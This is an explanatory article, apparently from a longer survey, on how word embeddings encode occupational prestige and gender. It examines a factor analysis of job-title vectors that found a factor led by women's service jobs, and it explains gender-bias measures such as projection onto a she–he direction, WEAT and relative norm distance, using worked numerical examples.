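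In Common Crawl, the text-based scale differed most from ISEI on doctors, dentists, pharmacists and solicitors, who have high ISEI scores but came out low on the text-based scale. Kmetty and colleagues suggest that the words around health occupations may reflect the unpleasantness of illness. They also suggest that because health workers treat people from every social class, their titles appear in texts about all of them. Kmetty's thesis extends this second reason to lawyers.

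This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and it doesn't easily account for *neurologist*, which is among the fifteen highest titles on the first factor even though neurologists also treat sick people. Perhaps writers more often mention neurologists as researchers or quote them as experts, which would put the word near *biologist* and *sociologist*. A word's position on the scale seems to depend on the topics it appears with as well as the job's prestige.

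### The search for pay and the appearance of gender

The ISEI is partly based on income, but none of the three factors looked like a ranking by pay. Kmetty writes that this surprised the researchers, who then expected income to appear as a fourth or fifth dimension and ran the larger models to check. The first three factors stayed roughly the same, and the new ones were as follows.

| Vectors | Titles named for the fourth factor | Fifth factor |
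|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | receptionist, waitress, babysitter, manicurist, hairdresser | health occupations |
| Wikinews | nanny, hairdresser, receptionist, babysitter, waitress | media and culture: novelist, poet, singer, composer |
| Wikinews Subwords | nanny, hairdresser, receptionist, babysitter, waitress | media and culture: the same titles |

Four occupation titles appear in all three lists for the fourth factor. The Common Crawl list contains the five titles with the highest loadings, while the other two contain examples of titles that scored high, so the lists are not quite equivalent. Even so, the agreement is striking compared with the fifth factor, which changed from health to culture when the texts changed. The three lists provide only two confirmations from different texts, because both Wikinews sets come from the same sources. Those two collections may also overlap, since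 a general web crawl can include Wikipedia pages.

In the three-factor solution, the same women's jobs had stood out only for their low loadings. Seven of the fifteen lowest titles on the knowledge factor in Common Crawl were *stewardess*, *babysitter*, *housemaid*, *barmaid*, *receptionist*, *waitress* and *maid*. The other eight included *courier*, *driver* and *vendor*. In the four-factor solution, at least three of the seven (*receptionist*, *waitress* and *babysitter*) loaded highly on a separate factor, while *courier* and *driver* were not among its leading titles.

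The results for *barber* partly test whether the group merely reflects a shared kind of work. Kmetty stresses in the thesis that *hairdresser* "and not barber" had a high loading, giving the English words because Hungarian *fodrász* can cover both. In the three-factor solution, *barber* was among the lowest titles on the first factor, along with *plumber*, *carpenter* and *bricklayer*. It was not among the top five on the fourth factor, but its loading could still be fairly high, and neither the thesis nor the preprint reports it.

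The absence of a pay factor is only limited evidence that the vectors lack information about pay. Kmetty and colleagues interpreted the factors by reading the job titles with high loadings, and they report no comparison with wage data. Pay also tends to rise with education and authority, so information about it could be spread over the first three factors instead of forming a separate one. Still, no group of titles obviously sorted by pay was as prominent in these vectors as the group of women's service jobs.

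The researchers also observed that the first factor's correlation with the ISEI kept falling as they added factors, but they give no values for the four- and five-factor solutions. For Common Crawl, the correlation rises from 0.64 with two factors to 0.71 with three, so the fall must begin after the third factor, unless they meant the best-matching factor, whose correlation drops from 0.79 to 0.71 over the same step. Either way, a model with more factors is less suitable for measuring status on a single scale, which may be another reason they preferred three.

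### Checks on stability

To test whether the results depended on the texts, Kmetty and colleagues correlated the loadings from Common Crawl with those from Wikinews. In the three-factor solution, the correlations were 0.97 for the first factor, 0.93 for the second and 0.82 for the third. The researchers did not report a correlation for the fourth factor. It might well be below 0.82, even though the leading titles were similar in both collections, because the correlations fall with each factor and the fifth factor covered a different subject in each collection.

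They also compared the position of each title in the two spaces directly. Each training run gives the axes an arbitrary orientation, so the cosine between a word's vectors in the two spaces is normally near zero. The researchers therefore used the 153,423 words in both vocabularies to fit a Procrustes rotation, which turns one whole space until its words line up as closely as possible with the same words in the other. The rotation leaves the cosines within that space unchanged.

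After this alignment, the average cosine between an occupation title's two vectors was 0.79. There is no fixed threshold for a strong match, but *Labrador* and *Beagle*, which have closely related meanings, have a cosine of about 0.7 within Common Crawl. The least stable titles, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.7, included *masseur*, *dishwasher*, *editor*, *dentist*, *bender* and *manicurist*. The low stability of *manicurist* may be why it is listed for the fourth factor in Common Crawl but not in Wikinews.

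More frequent titles had more stable positions (a correlation of 0.59), and so did titles with higher ISEI scores (0.36). High-status titles are also more frequent in these texts, but stability still had a correlation of 0.19 with ISEI scores after the researchers controlled for frequency. Titles such as *babysitter* and *waitress* have low ISEI scores, so the fourth factor is probably based on vectors that are somewhat less stable than those for *professor* and *chancellor*.

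### What the preprint leaves out about the fourth factor

The preprint devotes only a few sentences to the fourth factor, and it omits several results that would help in judging the gender interpretation.

The study has no table of loadings for the fourth factor. It lists the fifteen titles at each end of the first three factors in Common Crawl and Wikinews, with their ISEI scores, but only five titles and no numbers for the fourth. Readers therefore can't tell whether *receptionist* loads much more strongly than the twentieth title or only slightly more, or where *nurse*, *midwife*, *typist* and *policewoman*, which were all on the original list, fall on the factor. The position of *congresswoman* would be especially interesting, because the word states gender as plainly as *waitress* does but had the second-highest loading on the first factor in the three-factor solution for Wikinews Subwords,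 between *professor* and *biographer*.

Kmetty's thesis describes the factor as a separation by gender, but it also leaves out the titles with the lowest loadings and names only titles from the female end. If welders, roofers and soldiers had the lowest loadings, the factor would separate women's jobs from men's. If the lowest titles were a mix of men's jobs and jobs that men and women hold in similar numbers, the factor would only pick out a cluster of women's jobs.

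The researchers also did not compare the loadings with the female share of each occupation. The five leading titles in Common Crawl fit the label, since women hold most of the jobs in the matching American categories, but they are little evidence about the other 199. A correlation across all the titles would show whether the factor tracks female share or merely has some women's jobs at the top. The preprint gives neither a correlation between the fourth factor and the ISEI nor a measure of fit for the four-factor solution, so readers cannot tell how closely the factor is related to status or how much of the table of cosines the four factors explain.

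### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the factor analysis as of December 2026. It would not be difficult to replicate, because the vectors are public and the preprint's appendix lists the occupations. Kmetty and colleagues proposed a more ambitious follow-up, in which researchers would train new vectors on texts of their choice and treat two-word titles such as *social scientist* as single units. They could also limit the texts to one country or period, which is impossible with ready-made vectors.

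The nearest extension to language models is Libovický's (2023) *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, which studied sentence embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole sentence) in four multilingual models. Libovický inserted the names of countries and occupations into template sentences, machine-translated them into 12 European languages, and looked for the most prominent dimensions in the embeddings. For countries, the main dimension separated Eastern from Western Europe and followed economic strength. For occupations, the embeddings clearly separated high-prestige from low-prestige jobs when the prompt was about prestige. This job dimension was unrelated to the main country dimensions in three of the four models. The exception was a small model trained to imitate a larger one, in which occupational prestige was connected with country of origin.

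These results support the finding that text-based vectors contain a hierarchy of occupations, and extend it to other languages and to vectors that depend on context. They provide no evidence about the gender factor, because the study was about prestige and nationality. The study also used a cue about prestige, whereas the 2021 factor analysis used none, so any dimension could have come first in that analysis.

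Other researchers have asked language models about prestige directly instead of using the geometry of word embeddings. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, De Vries, Hill and Ruis prompted commercial models to make four scales, each for a different facet of prestige, and checked them against scales based on human ratings. They concluded that the method can produce valid measures, with some important limitations. A scale made this way measures what the prompt asks about, so it cannot reveal a dimension that nobody thought to include.

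## Why gender separates from prestige in a factor model

Kmetty and colleagues included no gender words in their analysis but still found a factor whose leading titles were women's jobs. Factor analysis produces an extra factor whenever a group of words is more alike than the earlier factors predict. Gender can make job titles alike in this way, but a shared kind of work could produce much the same result.

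### The model

Factor analysis tries to reproduce a large table of similarities from a much smaller table of loadings:

$$S \approx LL^{\mathsf T} + U$$

*S* holds the similarities between words, with a row and a column for every word. *L* holds the loadings, with a row for every word and a column for every factor, and *L*ᵀ is *L* with its rows and columns swapped. *U* affects only the diagonal of *S*, which holds each word's similarity to itself. *U* holds the part of that similarity that the word doesn't share with any other word.

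A factor model predicts the similarity of two different words by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products. A factor adds 0.64 to the predicted similarity if both words load 0.8 on it, but only 0.08 if they load 0.8 and 0.1. A factor therefore raises the predicted similarity most when both words load highly on it.

In Common Crawl, a three-factor model has 612 loadings to reproduce 20,706 similarities, so many of its predictions are somewhat wrong. These errors, called residuals, matter little if they have no pattern. But if nearly every pair of words within a group has a positive residual, adding a factor with high loadings on that group will remove many errors at once. The calculation uses only the similarities, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what the words have in common.

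### Four invented occupations

Suppose *surgeon* and *psychologist* have high prestige (*p* = 1), and *welder* and *receptionist* have low prestige (*p* = −1). *Surgeon* and *welder* are male-typed (*g* = 1), and *psychologist* and *receptionist* are female-typed (*g* = −1). Let the similarity between two different words be

$$0.4+0.2\,pp'+0.1\,gg'$$

where *p* and *g* describe one word and *p*′ and *g*′ the other. Any two words start with 0.4, because both name jobs. Having the same prestige adds 0.2 and differing in prestige subtracts 0.2. Gender works the same way, but with half the effect. A word's similarity to itself is 1, of which the formula accounts for 0.7, so the unique part is 0.3.

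Three factors reproduce this table exactly. Their loadings are the square roots of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with the appropriate signs.

| Occupation | General factor | Prestige factor | Gender factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| psychologist | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.32 |
| welder | 0.63 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| receptionist | 0.63 | −0.45 | −0.32 |

A factor's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared loadings in its column. It measures how much of the shared similarity the factor accounts for. The eigenvalues are 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the general factor, 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for prestige and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for gender. An analysis that extracts the largest factors first will therefore extract the general factor, which is what all jobs have in common, then prestige, then gender.

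With only the general and prestige factors, the predicted similarity is 0.6 for two jobs of equal prestige and 0.2 for two of unequal prestige. The table compares these predictions with the actual values.

| Pair | Actual similarity | Predicted by two factors | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon, psychologist | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| welder, receptionist | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| surgeon, welder | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
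| psychologist, receptionist | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| surgeon, receptionist | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| psychologist, welder | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Every pair of the same gender is 0.1 more alike than the two factors predict, and every mixed pair is 0.1 less alike. Prestige cannot explain this pattern, because the women's jobs have the same mix of high and low prestige as the men's. (A program fitting two factors to only four words would have eight loadings to adjust and six similarities to match, so it could hide some of these errors. It couldn't do so with several words of each kind.)

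The factors separate this cleanly because the example includes all four combinations of gender and prestige. Without *psychologist*, the only remaining women's job has low prestige, and the correlation between *p* and *g* rises from 0 to 0.5. The eigenvalues become 1.33, 0.61 and 0.16, so the third factor nearly disappears. The loadings on the second factor are now 0.67 for *surgeon*, −0.07 for *welder* and −0.39 for *receptionist*. This factor now includes part of the gender difference, so it separates *welder* from *receptionist* even though they have the same prestige in the example. A researcher would probably still call it a status factor.

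The real word list resembles this smaller example because it has few high-status, female-typed titles like *psychologist*. In the three-factor solution for Common Crawl, *stewardess* (ISEI 46.76) and *receptionist* (39.02) were among the fifteen lowest titles on the knowledge factor, while *plasterer* (18.02) and *roofer* (22.16) were not. That factor could partly reflect gender in the same way, but it could also reflect the difference between service work and the building trades.

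### Why a gender factor can be one-sided

The gender factor in the example has men's jobs at one end and women's jobs at the other, but the published job titles for the real fourth factor come only from the female end. Rotation can turn a two-sided contrast into a one-sided factor like this.

Take the general and gender factors and turn them by 45 degrees. The new loadings are

$$\frac{\text{general}-\text{gender}}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{general}+\text{gender}}{\sqrt2}$$

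On the factor defined by the left-hand formula, women's jobs load (0.63 + 0.32)/1.41 = 0.67 and men's jobs load (0.63 − 0.32)/1.41 = 0.22. On the factor defined by the right-hand formula, the two loadings are swapped. The rotation doesn't change the predicted similarities. For two women's jobs, the two factors together contribute 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 before the rotation and 0.67² + 0.22² ≈ 0.5 after it.

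The highest loadings on the left-hand factor all belong to women's jobs. Men's jobs have the lowest loadings, but these are small and positive rather than negative, because the factor now includes part of what all jobs have in common.

Varimax, the rotation that Kmetty and colleagues used, makes the squared loadings within each factor vary as much as possible, and such a turn increases that variation. Before the turn, the squared loadings within each of the two columns are all equal. Afterwards they are 0.45 for two of the words and 0.05 for the other two. With only these two factors, varimax would produce a turn of exactly 45 degrees. Researchers rotate because a table with a few high loadings per factor is easier to read. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) describes the ideal as a sparse table, in which each variable is strongly associated with only a few factors.

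The make-up of the word list can also make a factor look one-sided. Suppose nine titles in ten are male-typed, which is roughly the imbalance in the real list if neutral titles count as male. The average of *g* is then 0.8, so a male-typed title is 0.2 from the average and a female-typed title is 1.8 from it. Because female-typed titles are nine times as far from the average, they can dominate a factor even if the underlying contrast is symmetric between the sexes.

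A factor with women's jobs at one end and no obvious men's jobs at the other fits a true male–female contrast and a cluster of similar jobs equally well. Some methods produce only one-sided dimensions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a method that splits a table of similarities into dimensions on which no item can have a negative value. Applied to occupations, such a method could find a group of women's jobs but would need a separate dimension for men's jobs.

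### Why loadings on separate factors can correlate

Words' loadings on a gender factor can be correlated with their loadings on a prestige factor, even after varimax rotation. Varimax keeps the factors at right angles as dimensions, but it doesn't require their loadings to be uncorrelated across the words.

The turned factors in the example are at right angles, but every word that loads 0.67 on one loads 0.22 on the other, so the loadings have a correlation of −1 across the four words. The loadings on two factors can also be positively correlated. If some words are more similar than others to the whole list, perhaps because they are common, they can load fairly highly on several factors at once.

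The fourth factor therefore shows only that describing the vectors takes a dimension beyond the three that track knowledge and power. Its loadings could still be strongly related to the ISEI. Women's jobs could have lower status on average in these texts and still be more alike than their status predicts.

An oblique rotation drops the requirement of right angles and estimates how strongly the factors correlate. The model becomes

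$$S \approx L\Phi L^{\mathsf T}+U$$

where Φ is the table of correlations between factors. This looks like a direct way to measure how closely gender and prestige are related in text, but raw cosines can inflate the answer. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, tested software for factor-analysing embeddings on 50 personality statements, such as "I am the life of the party". They used sentence vectors from a language model and extracted the factors by minimum residual, as Kmetty and colleagues did, but used an oblique rotation. All 1,225 similarities were positive, from 0.39 to 0.94, and the five factors had correlations of 0.40 to 0.69 with each other. Yanitski and Westbury connect these high correlations with the similarity that all the statements share. Occupation titles also have positive cosines throughout, so an oblique gender factor might correlate positively with a prestige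 factor merely because both are made of job titles.

### How many factors to keep

A gender factor can be present in the similarities and still go unreported if the researcher keeps too few factors. The Kaiser rule, a traditional rule of thumb, keeps the factors with eigenvalues above 1 in the full table, including the unique parts. In the four-word example, those eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule would keep the general and prestige factors and drop gender. With three words of each kind instead of one, the three largest eigenvalues become 5.1, 2.7 and 1.5, so the rule would keep gender too. The words are no more gendered than before, so whether gender appears as a factor depends partly on how many women's jobs the researcher includes.

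Parallel analysis uses a less arbitrary threshold. It compares each eigenvalue with the corresponding one from random data and stops keeping factors at the first eigenvalue that is no larger. For embeddings, the random data can be the same number of random vectors of the same length. Yanitski and Westbury's statements had 4,096 numbers each, and with such long vectors the thresholds are only slightly above 1. With 204 words and 300 numbers per word, chance similarities are larger. The largest random eigenvalue is about 3.3 by a standard formula for random matrices, so a fourth factor would have to be much stronger to pass.

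Even then, passing parallel analysis would not prove much about the fourth factor, though failing it would be more informative. Yanitski and Westbury cite a test by Garrido and colleagues in which both the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis found too many dimensions in embeddings of personality items. Neither rule found the correct number in any of 500 simulated sets. One reason may be that random vectors lack the general similarity that real items share, which makes them too weak a baseline.

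The measure of fit that Kmetty and colleagues report, the root mean square residual, is even less helpful here. Yanitski and Westbury fitted their five-factor model to 100 sets of random vectors and got residuals of about 0.012 to 0.013, lower than the 0.032 for the real statements. Random vectors have cosines near zero, so even a poor model leaves small residuals. In 300 dimensions, the typical cosine between random vectors is 1/√300, or 0.058. A model with no factors would therefore have a residual of about 0.058 on random vectors, slightly lower than the 0.06 that the three-factor model achieved on real occupations. Both values are acceptable by the rule of thumb in Kmetty's thesis, so the rule cannot distinguish a good model from one with no factors.

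The residual is also insensitive to small groups. Suppose the similarities among ten women's jobs are all 0.2 higher than three factors predict. These jobs form only 45 of the 20,706 pairs, so removing all of those errors would lower the overall residual from 0.060 to about 0.059. A researcher watching that figure would hardly notice the change, although the group would be quite distinct.

There may be no single correct number of factors. As Yanitski and Westbury explain in *Semantic Factor Analysis of Language Model Embeddings* (2026), the manual for their software, fitting more factors to a table of embedding similarities usually reduces the error gradually, with no sharp bend to mark the right number. Each extra factor describes the occupations in finer detail. The best reason to take the fourth factor seriously is that similar job titles ranked highest on it in all three sets of vectors.

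### Gender, service work or word form

The five leading titles in Common Crawl name jobs that women mostly do, but these are also low- to middle-status jobs that involve serving people in person. A few titles marked as female might also have drawn other women's jobs towards them. The published results weaken some of these explanations more than others.

Low status alone is the easiest explanation for the factor to reject. *Babysitter* has an ISEI score of 24.98, close to those of *cook* (24.53) and *blacksmith* (25.63), and *receptionist* scores higher than *electrician* (36.35). If the factor merely collected low-status jobs, its leading titles should include some from the building trades, factories or kitchens, but the lists from all three sets of vectors have none.

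A stronger alternative explanation is that the titles separate by personal service rather than gender. In the three-factor solutions, female-typed service jobs made up seven of the fifteen lowest titles on the knowledge factor in Common Crawl and six of the fifteen in Wikinews. Both lists also include *waiter*, *courier* and *cleaner*, and the Wikinews list adds *barman*, *barista* and *janitor*. Men's and women's service jobs were close together in these solutions, as one would expect if the kind of work mattered most.

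The fourth factor seems to have divided this group. *Waitress* is among the titles listed for it in all three sets of vectors, but *waiter* is in none of the lists, although the two words describe the same work. *Hairdresser* also appears without *barber*. This suggests that the factor reflects gender rather than service work, but the evidence is only moderate because the published lists are so short. *Waiter* could have the sixth-highest loading in Common Crawl and still be left out.

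Gender-marked word forms cannot explain the factor on their own. Four of the five leading titles in Common Crawl don't specify the worker's sex, and *barmaid*, *housemaid* and *stewardess*, which do, are not among the five. *Congresswoman* also weakens this explanation because it loaded highly on the first of three factors in Wikinews Subwords, where shared spelling should have helped to connect it with *policewoman*. It might load on a fourth factor too, but its female form didn't stop it from being grouped with senior positions.

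Wording can still produce a factor. In Yanitski and Westbury's analysis, one of the five factors consisted of ten statements from four different personality traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". All ten were phrased as the absence of something. The other eight reverse-scored statements went to other factors, so wording only partly explained the grouping. The analysis used whole sentences, whereas a word vector built without spelling pieces doesn't directly encode a title's form. But the pronouns near gender-marked titles could group them in much the same way.

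"Women's personal service jobs" is probably the safest description of the factor, given what has been published. The broader label "gender" would be justified only if women's jobs outside personal service also had high loadings.

### Checks that could decide

The loadings of a few more titles would settle much of this. The table below gives the loading that each explanation predicts for them. All of these titles were on the original list, though some may have been too rare for the final analysis.

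| Titles | Gender | Low-status personal service | Marked female form |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, midwife | high | middling | low |
| typist, librarian | high | low | low |
| policewoman, congresswoman | high | low | high |
| waiter, barman, barber | low | high | low |

*Nurse* and *midwife* are useful because the jobs are strongly female-typed and involve personal care but require professional training. However, they are also medical titles, which formed a factor of their own when the researchers extracted five factors from Common Crawl. *Typist* and *librarian* avoid that problem because they aren't medical.

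Comparing pairs of titles would be an even more direct test. The list has *waiter* and *waitress*, *barman* and *barmaid*, *steward* and *stewardess*, *policeman* and *policewoman*, and *congressman* and *congresswoman*. The work is much the same within each pair. If the factor is about gender or marked forms, the female title should have the higher loading in all five pairs. If it is about service work, the two titles in each pair should have similar loadings, and the police and congressional titles should all have low ones.

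Repeating the analysis without the gender-marked titles would show whether the factor reflects gender or word form. If *receptionist*, *babysitter*, *manicurist* and *hairdresser* still lead a factor after *waitress*, *barmaid* and the titles ending in *-man* and *-woman* are removed, the factor does not depend on the marked forms. The test only requires deleting the marked titles' rows and columns from the table of cosines and running the same program again.

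Centring the vectors would help show whether the factor has a male end. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average vector of a questionnaire from each item's vector. This removes what all the items share, so opposites can have negative similarities. On a personality questionnaire, it widened the gap between the lowest and highest correlations between items for all five language models they tested, in one case from 0.14 to 1.19.

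In the four-occupation example, centring changes the similarities as follows:

- Jobs that differ only in gender go from 0.5 to 0.05.
- Jobs that differ only in prestige go from 0.3 to −0.33.
- Jobs that differ in both go from 0.1 to −0.71.

Subtracting the average word vector removes the general factor and leaves only the contrasts of prestige and gender. The gender interpretation would be much stronger if a centred analysis of the real titles put *welder*, *roofer* and *soldier* opposite *receptionist* and *hairdresser*. The average should come from a list with equal numbers of men's and women's jobs, or the imbalance described earlier will make the women's jobs stand out again. It also has to be taken across words. Yanitski and Westbury's default method instead subtracts the average of the numbers within each vector, which changed no similarity in their data by more than 0.001.

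An oblique rotation would be more informative after this kind of centring, because the shared similarity would no longer make all the factors correlate. Kmetty and colleagues don't say whether the other rotations they tried included an oblique one, and they give no separate results for the four-factor solution.

The most direct test of the gender label would compare the fourth-factor loadings with the female share of each occupation while holding the ISEI constant. Among titles with ISEI scores near 25, for example, loadings should rise from *blacksmith* and *carpenter* to *cook* and then *babysitter*. Controlling for how much each job involves serving the public would show whether female share still predicts the loadings. The test would have to exclude gender-marked titles, since official figures combine waiters with waitresses. Its main weakness would be that there are few female-typed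 titles, so a handful of words could determine the result.

More job titles could be added without repeating the analysis. *ALIGNS* (2025), a study of psychological measures, calculates a new item's loadings from its similarities to items already in the model. The same calculation could place *schoolteacher*, *dietitian* or *seamstress* on the existing fourth factor. Their loadings would be a fair test of the factor because these words were not used to create it.

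A researcher could also state the competing explanations in advance and compare them. *From keyword-based text measures to latent variables* (Pokropek, 2026) applies confirmatory factor analysis to word embeddings. The researcher specifies which words belong to which factor, then tests how well that structure reproduces the similarities between the words. One model could give all female-typed jobs a common factor, and another could give one to all service jobs, including *waiter* and *barber*. Which model fits better would matter more than whether either passed a conventional cutoff, because Pokropek found that models of only four to eight randomly chosen words often passed one of the usual cutoffs.

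## Measuring how gendered an occupation word is

Factor analysis finds a gender dimension only if gender affects the similarities among job titles strongly enough. To measure gender directly, researchers build a scale from the vectors of words such as *she* and *he*, then place each occupation word on it. The main scales date from 2016 to 2018. They use similar inputs but can give the same word quite different scores.

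An invented example makes the scales easier to compare. Dividing the earlier vector for *receptionist*, (4, 3), by its length of 5 gives (0.8, 0.6). The table lists four gender words, whose vectors also have length 1, and their cosines with *receptionist*.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with *receptionist* |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| woman | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| he | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 |
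| man | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 |

### A direction from one pair of words

The simplest scale comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, who wanted to find gender in word vectors so that they could remove it. They subtracted the vector for *he* from the vector for *she*. The result is a gender direction, an axis that runs from *he* towards *she*. An occupation's score is its projection onto that axis, or how far its vector extends along it:

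$$\text{score}(\mathbf{w})=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{she}-\mathbf{he})}{\lVert\mathbf{she}-\mathbf{he}\rVert}$$

In the example, *she* minus *he* is (0, 1.6), which has length 1.6. *Receptionist* scores (0.96 − 0)/1.6 = 0.60, on the female side. *Welder*, with the vector (0.8, −0.6), scores −0.60.

Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They left out titles such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling indicates gender. The twelve occupations that scored most female were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer and guidance counselor. The twelve that scored most male were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot and boss. Several, such as *socialite* and *protege*, are not really occupations.

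To check the scores, the researchers asked ten American crowd workers per title whether the occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ranking by projection correlated with the ranking by these ratings at 0.51. It correlated more strongly, at 0.81, with the ranking by projection in a second embedding, GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl.

A scale based on a single pair of words is unreliable because the two words differ in more than gender. *Man* can also mean humankind, or be an exclamation or a verb, as in "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred *she* and *he* because these words are common and have fewer other meanings. In the invented example, replacing *she* and *he* with *woman* and *man* lowers the score of *receptionist* from 0.60 to 0.14.

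### Combining several pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*. They first tested each pair on 100 words that crowd workers had suggested as female or male by definition, such as *waitress*. They classed a word as female if it was closer to the female member of the pair. This classification was correct for 93 percent of the words with *daughter–son* and 75 percent with *Mary–John*.

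They then took the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that best fits them all:

$$\mathbf{g}=\arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert=1}\sum_i(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})^2$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the difference for one pair, scaled to length 1. In the example, the scaled differences are (0, 1) for *she–he* and (−0.48, 0.88) for *woman–man*. The best direction is midway between them, at (−0.25, 0.97), and *receptionist* scores 0.38 on it. With the ten real pairs, the first component explained most of the variation in the differences, far more than it would for random vectors, so the pairs largely share a common direction.

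Ignoring sign, the average projection of the 327 occupation words was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. However, a random vector with 300 entries would have an average projection of about 0.046 on any fixed direction. The typical occupation word is therefore only weakly gendered on this scale, unlike the words in the lists of extremes.

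Another way to combine words is to average all the female vectors, average all the male vectors, and project onto the difference:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{w})=\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{f}}-\bar{\mathbf{m}})}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{f}}-\bar{\mathbf{m}}\rVert}$$

The averages in the example are (0.44, 0.88) for the female words and (0.78, −0.54) for the male ones, so *receptionist* scores 0.58/1.46 = 0.40. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) used this version on tweets from 2018. This version doesn't need matched pairs, but one unsuitable word in a short list can shift the average.

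Neither way of combining words corrects a fault that all the words share. Words for men also do not always lie on the male side. In the Google News vectors, *male* projected slightly toward the female side. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this may come from phrases such as "male nurse", since writers tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

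Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, borrowed their approach from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under time pressure, and faster responses to a pairing suggest that they associate the two ideas. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines in place of response times. For a word *w*, a list *A* of female words and a list *B* of male words, the association is

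$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a})-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

For *receptionist*, this is 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. The full test compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as a set of office jobs and a set of building jobs. Its effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

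To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the one between the original sets. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reproduced every human association they tested in word embeddings. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The corresponding effect size in about 39,000 people was 0.72. The researchers stress that the two effect sizes are not comparable, because the first describes variation among words and the second describes variation among people.

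To score a single occupation, they divided its association by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the gender words:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x})}$$

The standard deviation of the four cosines for *receptionist* is 0.36, so the score is 0.58/0.36 = 1.59. The survey of two whole vocabularies described earlier uses this score as its effect size.

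The single-word score measures how consistently a word leans towards one gender, not how strongly. If a word had a cosine of 0.11 with every female word and 0.10 with every male word, its association would be only 0.01, but the standard deviation would be 0.005, so the score would be 2, the highest possible. A word with a large but uneven lean, such as *receptionist* in the example, scores lower.

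### Relative norm distance

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used straight-line distance instead of angles. They averaged the male words and the female words and compared an occupation's distance from each average:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{w})=\lVert\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{m}}\rVert-\lVert\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{f}}\rVert$$

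The word *receptionist* is 1.14 from the male average and 0.46 from the female average, so its score is 1.14 − 0.46 = 0.68. A positive score means the word is closer to the female average. (The published article's text describes the subtraction the other way round, but its graphs follow this convention.) To score a list of occupations, the researchers combined the scores of its words.

This measure is closely related to the projections. If **w** has length 1, a little algebra gives

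$$\text{score}(\mathbf{w})=\frac{2\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{f}}-\bar{\mathbf{m}})+\lVert\bar{\mathbf{m}}\rVert^2-\lVert\bar{\mathbf{f}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{m}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{f}}\rVert}$$

The first term in the numerator is twice the difference in average cosine. The other two terms are the same for every occupation and depend on how tightly each list of gender words clusters, because the average of similar vectors is longer than the average of dissimilar ones. In the example they add up to −0.07, so an occupation with equal average cosines to the two lists would score slightly male unless the researcher rescales both averages to the same length.

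The constant hardly affects how occupations rank. In their 2017 preprint, Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between this measure and its cosine version for occupations in the Google News vectors. But the constant does affect what a score of zero means, and therefore any claim that occupations as a whole lean male.

### Comparison with labour statistics

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found a correlation of 0.90 between their single-word scores and the percentage of women in 50 American occupations in 2015. Government categories often have names of several words, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to *engineer*, for example, and dropped occupations that no single word could name. Their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with scores from the Google News vectors.

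Garg and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Their preprint compares 66 occupations in the Google News vectors with women's share of each job in 2015, expressed as log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The published article uses percentages instead, which slightly improved the fit. The table lists R², the proportion of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For the 2017 study, R² is 0.90 squared, or 0.81.

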